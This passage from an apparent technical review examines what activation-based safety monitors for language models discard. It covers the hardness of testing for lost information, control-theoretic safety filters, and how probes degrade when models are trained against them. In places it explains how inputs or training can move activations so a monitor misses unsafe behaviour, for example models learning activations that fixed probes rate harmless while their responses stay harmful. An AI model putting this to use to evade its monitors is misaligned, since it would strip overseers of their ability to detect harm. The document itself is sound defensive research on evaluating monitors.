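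The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, within the range of the standard classifiers Jacobsen and colleagues compared it with, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. They attribute the problem to the training objective. If part of the vector predicts the class well enough on ordinary images, training does not push the classifier to use the evidence in the rest.

Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it miss changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested a classifier designed to ignore changes up to a set size. The test images were altered within that limit, but people saw a different class. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. A monitor trained to ignore small changes in activations could have the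 same problem if some of those changes matter.

### A small average loss can hide a large worst case

Suppose a monitor discards a coordinate x₂ that normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 within a fibre, and each unit of x₂ adds 0.5 to the log-odds of unsafe behaviour. If the risk is 5% at x₂ = 0, moving x₂ by one standard deviation changes the risk only to about 4.5% or 5.5%. The grouping loss is about 0.00002, while the unavoidable squared error is about 0.05.

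If an input could raise x₂ by 8 units, the log-odds would rise by 4, from −2.94 to 1.06, and the risk would rise from 5% to about 74%, but the monitor's score would not change. The projection is nearly sufficient on average but far from sufficient in the worst case, because activations that almost never occur have almost no effect on the average.

A designer would learn little about this danger from ordinary data. A move of 8 units is 40 standard deviations, so the 74% figure depends on the assumption that the log-odds keep rising at the same rate far beyond anything in the dataset. That rate is also hard to measure, because at a risk of 5% the designer would need about 19,000 labelled examples for the estimated slope to be three standard errors from zero, and would have to know in advance to test x₂.

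### Can real inputs make the move?

A chat user can change a model's activations only by changing the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, different prompts produce different activations. The full activations are therefore enough, in principle, to tell any two prompts apart, and a monitor that confuses two prompts does so because of its projection or later processing.

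Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered model's activations. This is because prompts correspond to isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point almost never gives another. In tests on three small models, they searched for the tokens whose unsteered activations were closest to the steered ones. This usually recovered the original prompt, even under strong steering, so the steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt's without bringing them close to another prompt's.

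There may therefore be no real text that moves the activation 8 units along x₂. But the result doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. An adversary also needs only some dangerous activation that scores below the alarm threshold, not a particular one, and a fibre has 4,095 dimensions in which one might lie.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for almost all weights, a standard transformer can produce any output vectors from some choice of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input. This is relevant to someone who can set the embeddings, but they note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to text prompts, whose embeddings come from a fixed list. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could find the right embeddings with a feasible amount of computation.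 Nobody has measured how far a text prompt can move an activation along the directions that a safety monitor discards.

### A failure that no later monitor can detect

Robotics offers firmer results because engineers can often write down how a system moves. A safety filter overrides a robot's controller before the robot becomes unsafe. Some filters use only a short vector z, which a neural network called an encoder computes from the robot's state or sensors. The encoder has the same role as a monitor's projection.

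Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which such a filter cannot work. It has two variables:

dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂.

Here u is the controller's action. The system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ is at least zero, and the encoder keeps only x₁.

Suppose a = −1, ℓ = 0.5, the controller applies no input (u = 0) and x₁ starts at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, it stays there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ becomes negative after about three units of time. Since x₁ and u are zero throughout in both cases, a monitor that uses only their history must produce the same output for the safe and the unsafe system, however much memory or computation it has. Checking the filter's predictions would not help, because a model of x₁ would predict it exactly.

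This failure depends on three properties of the discarded direction, x₂. It never affects what the encoder keeps, x₁, it grows over time, and safety decreases without limit as it grows. If x₂ affected x₁, a monitor could infer x₂ from how x₁ changed. If x₂ shrank over time, it would stay within a known range. If safety depended on tanh(x₂) instead of x₂, a filter could guarantee safety without knowing x₂ by keeping x₁ below 1 − ℓ, because tanh(x₂) never exceeds 1.

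In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a real robot arm to show how a hidden variable can make a safety filter fail. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

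Accuracy would have overstated how informative the first filter's input was. A linear probe on the ordinary camera's encoding identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but the encoding removed only an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about the label. The infrared camera alone gave 97% accuracy and removed 80% of the uncertainty.

### What a guarantee costs

Mootz and colleagues measure the worst-case loss with a quantity they call the fibre defect. For each reachable fibre, choose a reference state x_z. The defect is then

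D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x in the fibre.

This is how much less safe the true state can be than the reference state. It is zero if safety is constant on the fibre. Unlike the grouping loss, it does not depend on how often each state occurs.

A filter works with a barrier φ(z), a function of the encoder's output that estimates how safe the system is. Three conditions must hold. The barrier must never exceed h at the reference state, the defects must have a finite maximum D̄, and the controller must prevent φ from falling faster than αφ, according to the filter's model of how z moves. If the system starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α, the true safety at every later time t satisfies

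h(x(t)) ≥ φ(z(t)) − D(z(t)) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

Here γ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how z moves, and L is the steepest slope of φ. The term Lγ/α comes from earlier work, and Mootz and colleagues add the defect. The final bound is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety, and the designer has to build the margin into the barrier and check that the controller can still enforce it.

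For example, suppose the same system has a = 0.8, b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, with x₁ held at 0.5 and x₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier φ = 1 − x₁ is 0.5. Since x₂ drifts towards 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8, the defect relative to x₂ = 0 is 0.4, so h never falls below 0.1. If a is below 0.5, x₂ eventually exceeds 1 and the system becomes unsafe, but the barrier is still 0.5.

For a linear system, dx/dt = Ax + Bu with z = Cx, there is a nearly complete test. A direction v is permanently hidden if CAᵏv = 0 for every k, so that it affects neither current nor later outputs of the encoder. Some hidden components shrink over time and others grow. If h is a weighted sum plus a constant and does not depend on any growing hidden component, Mootz and colleagues call it safety-detectable. They prove that the defect is finite if h is safety-detectable, and that otherwise no continuous function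 of z can be a certificate, meaning a function that never overstates safety. The theorem requires the visible part of the system to stay bounded and excludes hidden components that neither grow nor shrink. The proof that no certificate exists also requires some variety in the starting states.

This condition is weaker than sufficiency because it allows an encoder to discard a direction that affects safety, as long as the direction's influence dies out. An engineer can check the condition using A, C and the weights in h before training a controller.

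Mootz and colleagues also trained encoders to compress four numbers, which describe a cart balancing a pole, to two. Safety depended on the cart's position. They trained 30 encoders normally and 30 with an added requirement that a linear readout recover the position. The two groups copied an expert controller equally well, and their model errors overlapped. The median estimated defect was 0.803 for the ordinary encoders and 0.032 for those trained with the added requirement.

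With these estimates, the bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the position requirement and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on its track. All 59 of these systems stayed on the track, so the two groups didn't differ in observed safety. Because the estimates come from samples, they help to compare encoders but don't certify any of them.

### What carries over to language models?

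If two texts give the same projection at every token a monitor reads, no later processing of those projections can distinguish the texts.

A natural counterpart to the fibre defect is the largest log-odds of unsafe behaviour in the reachable part of a fibre minus the log-odds the monitor reports. Adding this difference to each reported log-odds would ensure the monitor never understates the risk. In the 5% example, if x₂ can reach 8, the difference is 4 and the monitor must report 74%. If x₂ can never exceed three standard deviations, or 0.6, the difference is 0.3 and the monitor can report 6.6%. The guarantee therefore depends on a bound on how far inputs can move the discarded coordinates.

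The results about growing and shrinking directions are harder to transfer to language models. A language model has a kind of dynamics, because each token's activation affects later ones and the generated tokens become part of its input. A signal that a monitor discards at one token could therefore appear in the monitor's projection at a later token. But no known linear equation describes this process, and there is no proven rate at which such signals fade.

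One condition of the impossibility result cannot hold for a language model's unsafe probability, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A monitor that always raises the alarm misses no unsafe cases, so the useful question for language models is how many false alarms a monitor must raise to guarantee that it misses none.

### When an adversary controls some of the measurements

Mootz and colleagues assume a fixed controller and a known set of starting states. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) adds an adversary. In the mobile network it studies, a learned controller balances load between cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller if a cell comes close to overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which the adversary may control.

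Suppose the adversary can falsify any q measurements and the others are exact. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can keep the network safe without interrupting normal operation if and only if the quantity that determines safety can still be recovered after removing any 2q measurements. The threshold is 2q rather than q because two different network states may both fit the data, each with a different set of q measurements assumed false. The "only if" part assumes that the untrusted controller can push the system along the hidden direction. This assumption failed in 5 of 14 configurations, mostly because there were too few actuators, and in those configurations the hidden direction posed no such threat.

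The monitor only has to recover the quantities that safety depends on, just as a sufficient projection only has to keep the directions that affect the label. In a network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one falsified measurement if safety depended on the load in every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load.

Measurements outside the adversary's control made a larger difference. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could tolerate one falsified phone measurement. Adding a third trusted counter made it work even if all six phone measurements were falsified, because the three counters alone were enough to determine the network's state.

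If the condition fails, a monitor can still guarantee safety by assuming the worst state consistent with its measurements. In a simulation without noise where the safe limit was 1, a monitor that accepted a single consistent state let the load deviation reach 52.9 and never intervened. A worst-case monitor intervened at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58. Worst-case monitoring also causes unnecessary interruptions, which an adversary may be able to trigger.

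*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a cautious monitor differently, as one that never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would. The ideal monitor reports the average risk given the observations, so in the 5% example it would report about 5% even if x₂ were 8. The paper's method learns a range for each uncertain probability in a model of the system and reports the highest risk those ranges allow. This protects against errors in the learned model but, as Skurka and colleagues acknowledge, not against what the observations leave out.

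### Defences and their limits

Keeping more directions makes the fibres smaller, but this helps only if p varies along the new directions. Widening Doda's probes to 1,024 numbers did not reliably reduce their misses on disguised requests. A direction like x₂, which barely affects the risk in ordinary data, would be especially hard for a training method to find.

Reading several layers and token positions can also help, since an adversary's input then has to leave every projection unchanged at once. But a monitor that combines every layer into a single weighted sum still keeps only one number. Separate scores would keep one number per layer, though all of them might miss the same signal.

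A monitor could also raise an alarm when the discarded part of an activation looks unusual. In the 5% example, checking that x₂ stayed within five standard deviations would keep the risk from exceeding 8%. But a designer who knew to check x₂ could have the monitor read it instead.

A general check on all the discarded coordinates is weaker. Suppose there are 4,095 of them, independent and normal, each with variance 1. The sum of their squares averages 4,095, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 40 standard deviations along x₂ would add 1,600 and be easy to detect. A shift of 16 would add only 256, so a check set three standard deviations above the average would often miss it, although the risk would have risen from 5% to about 21%. Harmless inputs, such as text in a rare language, can also produce unusual activations, so a stricter check would cause more false alarms. If the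 model may have changed, the check needs activations from an earlier version as a reference. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) raises this requirement and leaves open whether such a check would work against an adversary who expects it.

Using two monitors can catch more attacks than using one if they miss different attacks. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Two probes on the same model may well miss the same attacks, because both depend on activations that the user's text determines. Kim and colleagues' infrared camera helped because it measured something that the ordinary camera barely recorded. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent might be a record of its tools' actions that the agent cannot alter. By Al-Eryani's argument, a monitor that reads only messages from the agents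 it oversees has no trusted measurement.

Monitors can also stop being independent of each other during training. A LessWrong post, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, reports tentative evidence that training a model on feedback from one monitor can make a second monitor, not used in training, less accurate.

### Training a model against its monitors

Developers sometimes reward a model during training for activations or responses that a probe rates as safe. This can undermine the probe more than unusual prompts can, because training can change both the activations and how they relate to behaviour.

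*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training models against fixed probes with training them against probes that the researchers kept updating. They used two models that complied with harmful requests, including one whose refusals had been removed. With fixed probes, the models learned to produce activations that the probes rated as harmless, but their responses remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept the probes current with the changing activations, harmfulness fell substantially, though part of this reduction came from garbled answers, especially in one model. In a third model, trained against dishonesty probes, a measure of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

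The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models that had been trained against updated probes. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Linear probes could therefore still detect both properties, at least on held-out examples from the same source as the probes' training data.

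Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found that new probes worked well. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer less toxic responses, using either a text classifier or probes to choose the preferred response in each pair. Before training, 23% of the model's responses were toxic, and the table shows the results after training.

| What chose the preferred response | Toxic responses | AUROC of old probes not used in training | AUROC of new probes |
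|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest to detect after training with the text classifier, which never read the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to preserve the features a probe reads to learn the probe's preferences. Each method had only one training run, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

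Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the training loss, which gives the model a more direct incentive to change its activations. The probes used in training then had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, while new probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. They conclude that training with many probes adds little if developers can train new ones afterwards.

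These experiments support retraining monitors whenever a model changes, but they don't show that retraining would work under stronger pressure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites earlier work in which attacks optimised against activation-based defences evaded them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* limits its safety claim to models that haven't been trained to evade its readout. Retraining also requires new labelled examples of the unsafe behaviour, which a developer may not have.

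## How can a claim that nothing was lost be tested?

The claim that a monitor's projection loses nothing means that no predictor, however complex, could do better with the whole activation than with the coordinates the monitor keeps. A developer can check this by training predictors on both and comparing their performance. A clear improvement from using the whole activation counts against the claim, but the lack of one doesn't prove it.

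### Comparing two predictors

A residual-information test has five steps:

1. Fix the layer, the token positions and the projection B.
2. Divide the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets, keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set.
3. Train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, to estimate the unsafe probability from B'X.
4. Train a predictor of the same kind on B'X together with the full activation X.
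5. On each test case, subtract the log loss of the full-activation predictor from that of the B'X predictor. Average these gains and calculate their standard error.

If both predictors are as good as their inputs allow, the average gain estimates the log loss that the projection adds. Suppose the average gain is 0.05 bits over 2,000 test cases, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits across cases. The standard error is 0.6/√2,000, or about 0.013 bits, so the average gain is nearly four standard errors above zero.

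Similar comparisons are common in statistics. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the version for a single measurement, which subtracts the held-out loss of a model trained with that measurement from the held-out loss of a model trained without it. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) describes such comparisons as the typical way to judge whether a neural network needs particular inputs. A monitor's developer should leave out all the discarded directions together, because if two of them carry the same signal, each would seem unnecessary when left out alone.

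*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why step 4 includes B'X. The paper measures what each layer of a language model contributes beyond the word itself when predicting, for example, the word's part of speech. Subtracting the performance of a probe on the word from that of a probe on the layer penalises the layer for whatever information about the word it has lost. In ELMo, an older language model, this made one layer look 0.04 bits worse than the layer below. When the probes on both layers also received the word's vector, the difference fell to 0.02 bits.

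The linear projection B'X can't contain information that X lacks, because it is computed from X. But a predictor with 4,096 inputs and only 100 unsafe examples may fail to find the monitor's directions again, and including B'X as an input supplies them directly.

Because unsafe cases are rare, a developer may prefer a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. Balancing the classes doesn't change whether the projection is sufficient. If the activations within each class stay the same, changing the share of unsafe cases adds the same constant to every activation's log-odds, so log-odds that depended only on B'x still do. Balancing does change the size of the gain in bits.

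### What a gain shows and what its absence leaves open

A gain is evidence of lost information only if the B'X predictor is close to the best possible one. In the earlier example, where behaviour is unsafe when |x₂| exceeds 1.96, a monitor that keeps x₂ loses nothing, but a neural network on the full activation would still show a large gain over a linear predictor on x₂. Comparing the network with the monitor's own score has the same flaw, because the monitor may have poor weights. If B'X has only a few coordinates, the developer can check for this problem by training larger predictors on it with more data until the loss stops falling.

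A lack of gain is harder to interpret because it shows only that this predictor did no better in this sample. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number. On Pythia-410M, a quadratic probe on 60 scores from simpler linear probes had an AUROC of 0.955. A probe on the full activations of both words, including the products of matching coordinates, reached 0.723. The 60 scores were computed from those activations, so the activations contain at least as much information. The second probe failed to extract it, so comparing the two probes wouldn't show a developer what the scores had lost.

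To find out how sensitive the test is, the developer can remove from B a direction known to matter and run the test again. If the test doesn't detect this deliberate loss, finding no gain with the original B is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

Hewitt and colleagues measure usable information, which is how much a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can reduce log loss. The result therefore depends explicitly on the predictors chosen. This measure is more useful for monitors than the strict definition of information, under which almost any single direction loses nothing. Nearly every monitor would therefore pass a test that allowed unlimited predictors and data.

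### No valid test can detect every loss

The claim that nothing was lost means that the label is conditionally independent of the activation given B'X. A test of this claim has level 5% if it reports a loss at most 5% of the time when there is none. Its power is the probability that it reports a loss when there is one.

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for continuous variables, a test that falsely reports a loss at most 5% of the time for every distribution without one will detect a loss at most 5% of the time for any distribution with one. At any sample size, such a test does no better than reporting a loss at random 5% of the time. The result also holds for a yes-or-no label, as long as the kept coordinates are continuous.

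The proof hides the discarded information in distant digits of what the monitor keeps. Suppose a monitor keeps z = 0.5370 and discards x = 0.82, which helps predict the label. We can construct another distribution in which the later digits of z copy x, so that z becomes 0.5370000082. Discarding x now loses nothing, because x can be read from z. But the data look almost the same, so a test that reports a loss for the original distribution will do so nearly as often for the new one. Since the new distribution has no loss, the test may report one at most 5% of the time, so it can detect the original loss barely more than 5% of the time.

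Shah and Peters require the 5% limit to hold for all distributions without a loss at the same sample size. Most practical tests guarantee only that, for each such distribution, the rate of false reports falls to 5% as data accumulate. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that no test of this weaker kind can eventually detect every loss either. For some distributions with a loss, any such test will report the loss barely more than 5% of the time in the long run. Sutherland applies this result to testing whether a subset of coordinates is enough to predict a continuous outcome, such as a severity score. The result also covers linear projections, because a suitable change of coordinates turns any linear projection into a subset of coordinates.

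Sutherland also constructs a test that eventually detects every loss above a chosen size, but the amount of data it needs has no general bound.

### Assumptions that restore power

The distributions in these proofs change drastically with tiny changes in the kept coordinates. A developer can exclude them by assuming that the unsafe probability and the distribution of the discarded coordinates both vary smoothly with the kept ones. Sutherland cites several tests that work under such assumptions. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for monitors, since a probe that depended on the tenth digit of a score would be useless in practice.

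*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists another option, which is to know or accurately estimate the distribution of the discarded coordinates given the kept ones. The developer can then replace the discarded coordinates with random draws from that distribution and see whether predictions get worse. Estimation doesn't require labels, so the developer could use ordinary traffic, but modelling thousands of coordinates accurately is difficult.

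The claim can also be tested if the kept coordinates take only a few distinct values, because the developer can check at each value whether the label is related to the discarded coordinates. However, rounding a continuous score to create such values can produce false findings of lost information. If the risk rises with x₁ and the monitor keeps x₁, cases with the same rounded value still differ in x₁, so a discarded coordinate correlated with x₁ would seem informative even if it added nothing.

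Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on two accurate regressions. For a discarded coordinate x, a label y and kept coordinates z, the developer predicts x and y separately from z, then multiplies the two errors:

R = (x − f(z))(y − g(z)).

The test statistic T is √n times the mean of R, divided by the standard deviation of R. If nothing was lost, T is approximately standard normal, provided the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. A value of |T| above 1.96 then indicates a loss at the 5% level.

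The test works well on the earlier example, in which x₁ was the sum of a signal and a disturbance, each 1 or −1, and x₂ was the disturbance alone. Suppose the monitor keeps only x₁. In half of all cases, x₁ is 0 and the errors for x₂ and the label have opposite signs, so R is −0.5. In the other half, x₁ determines both x₂ and the label, so R is 0. The mean of R is −0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so 100 cases give T ≈ −10.

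When the monitor discards several coordinates, Shah and Peters use the largest absolute value of T. With 4,000 independent coordinates, the threshold would rise from 1.96 to about 4.4. The test also misses losses that don't produce a correlation between the errors. For example, if behaviour is unsafe when |x₂| exceeds 1.96 and the monitor discards x₂, R averages zero. Adding x₂² to the list of coordinates would reveal this loss, but the developer would have to think of adding it.

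Inaccurate regressions can cause the opposite error, a false report of loss. If both regression errors still depend on z, they can be correlated even though nothing was lost. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) identifies regression error as a key cause of false reports in a popular family of tests. It also finds that the choices needed for good power tend to increase false reports.

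### When the monitor misses nothing

Sometimes a developer only wants to know how many unsafe cases a monitor misses at its alarm threshold. Suppose it catches all 300 cases in an independent sample of unsafe behaviour. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when m is 0.99%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in n cases, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

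The calculation requires independent cases. If the 300 cases are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the monitor either catches or misses all versions of a request, there are only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5%. If the sample instead contains 30 cases from each of ten kinds of unsafe behaviour, the bound for each kind is also 9.5%. The 1% bound applies only to a mixture like the one in the sample, so it doesn't cover kinds of attack that the sample left out.

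If one exchange in 1,000 in real traffic is unsafe, collecting 300 unsafe cases means labelling about 300,000 randomly chosen exchanges. Labelling only the exchanges that set off the alarm would take much less work, but it could never reveal the unsafe exchanges that the monitor missed.

A small sample of unflagged exchanges doesn't help much either. Suppose 0.1% of all traffic is unsafe, the monitor flags 1% of traffic, and reviewers find nothing unsafe among 3,000 unflagged exchanges. The unsafe rate among unflagged exchanges could still be 0.1%, in which case the monitor would be missing 99% of unsafe cases.

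### What a set of probes reads

Lee and Kondor give a way to describe what several probes together keep and discard. The probe-invisible subspace contains the directions that every probe discards. The probe-visible quotient treats activations that differ only along those directions as the same point, so each point of the quotient is one fibre. To compute the quotient, they stack the probes' weight vectors into a matrix, take its singular value decomposition and keep the directions whose singular values exceed a thousandth of the largest.

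Lee and Kondor also give a reason to use polynomial probes. Under mild conditions, two models that give identical output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. They argue that a family of probes should therefore not depend on the coordinate system, so if it contains a probe, it should also contain the version that gives the same scores after such a change of coordinates. They prove that the only finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions with this property, apart from the zero space, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes.

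This is a reason to try quadratic probes after linear ones, but it doesn't rule out other kinds. A neural network of fixed size can also absorb a change of coordinates in its first layer. The theorem excludes such networks because they don't form a linear space, since the sum of two may require a larger network. The argument about identical outputs also applies only to the final layer, while most monitors read earlier ones.

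A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor mostly use a smaller version that multiplies two linear scores and adds a third, which needs about 12,300. These rank-one probes don't form a linear space either, so the theorem doesn't single them out.

The gains from quadratic probes depend on the label. In a synthetic test where the label was 1 when two hidden signs matched, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.501 and a full quadratic probe had an accuracy of 1. For subject–verb agreement, which also depends on whether two features match, rank-one probes on the 60 scores had AUROCs of 0.901 to 0.955 in three Pythia models, compared with 0.733 to 0.755 for linear probes. Full quadratic probes overfitted and had AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.872.

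Lee and Kondor also tested a safety label, policy mismatch, which is 1 when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-one probe had 0.976 when given one score for the request's risk and another for refusal. All three labels involve an interaction by design, so these results don't show how often ordinary safety labels need quadratic probes.

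### Moving probes from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes on two models compute the same set of functions of the input text, an invertible linear map takes one model's quotient to the other's. Moving probes to another model then requires matching only the directions the probes read, not the full activations.

To test this, they trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and ran both Qwen and Mistral-7B on about 21,000 unlabelled texts. They fitted a linear map from Mistral's activations to the 11 coordinates used by the Qwen probes, then applied the probes without labels from Mistral. The table gives AUROCs, with an untrained model as a control.

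| Label | Qwen | Mistral | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes transferred well, but the jailbreaking probe did not. A classifier using only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.981 on the same jailbreaking data. The texts used to fit the map also matter. In a transfer to a smaller Qwen model, fitting the map on film reviews alone preserved sentiment detection but reduced the AUROC for toxicity to 0.596.

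Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose the safest of eight answers sampled from Mistral. Harmful compliance fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, with refusals of harmless requests at 5%.

Lee and Kondor also tested three held-out labels that their set of eight probes did not cover. For each label, they calculated an in-span fraction, the share of the squared length of the held-out probe's weight vector that lies in the span of the eight probes' weight vectors. They then transferred each held-out probe to Mistral twice, once through the directions that the eight probes read and once through a map between full activations.

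| Held-out label | In-span fraction | AUROC through the eight probes' directions | AUROC through full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harmful content | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Lee and Kondor consider the lower scores useful because they expose gaps in coverage that the full map hides. In a larger test, 5 of 21 labels had an in-span fraction below 0.05 but an AUROC of at least 0.75 through the full map on all three target models. Lee and Kondor call these cases silent failures, although the monitors worked on the test data. The difference between the two AUROCs is the relevant result for a developer who wants to know what a set of probes discards. Training a new probe for privacy violations on the eight coordinates would show whether those coordinates lack the information or the transferred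 weights were wrong.

The in-span fraction is appealing because a developer can calculate it before collecting any data from the new model. Across 18 labels, it correlated with AUROC on Mistral at 0.80. But 11 of those labels were in the set of probes, so their in-span fractions were close to 1 by construction. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between covered and uncovered labels.

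In a separate experiment, Lee and Kondor removed each of 13 probes in turn and transferred it through the other 12. The in-span fraction is the share of the removed probe's squared length that lies in the span of the other 12. In the published figures for Mistral, its correlation with AUROC is only about 0.08. Jailbreaking had an in-span fraction of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.927, while privacy had a higher fraction, 0.21, and an AUROC of 0.470. Like other shares of squared length, the in-span fraction doesn't measure information, so it can't replace a test with labels.

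### What a monitor's report should state

A claim that a monitor loses nothing is meaningful only for a particular label, activation and set of inputs. The table uses an invented monitor to show what a report could contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | Harmful output, as judged by two reviewers who read the whole exchange |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 20 of 32 |
| Token positions | Average over the tokens of the response |
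| Kept dimensions | 10, with the weight matrix and any rescaling of the activations |
| Input families tested | 300 independent unsafe cases each from chats, coding tasks and long documents, with the misses in each; no languages other than English |
| Residual-information result | Gain of 0.01 bits per case, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04, on 2,000 test cases, half of them unsafe |

The last entry needs a description of the predictors and the amount of training data, because a weak predictor would also show no gain. It should also include the result of removing a direction known to matter. For the test to cover information lost by averaging over tokens, the developer would have to give the full-activation predictor the unaveraged activations of all the tokens.
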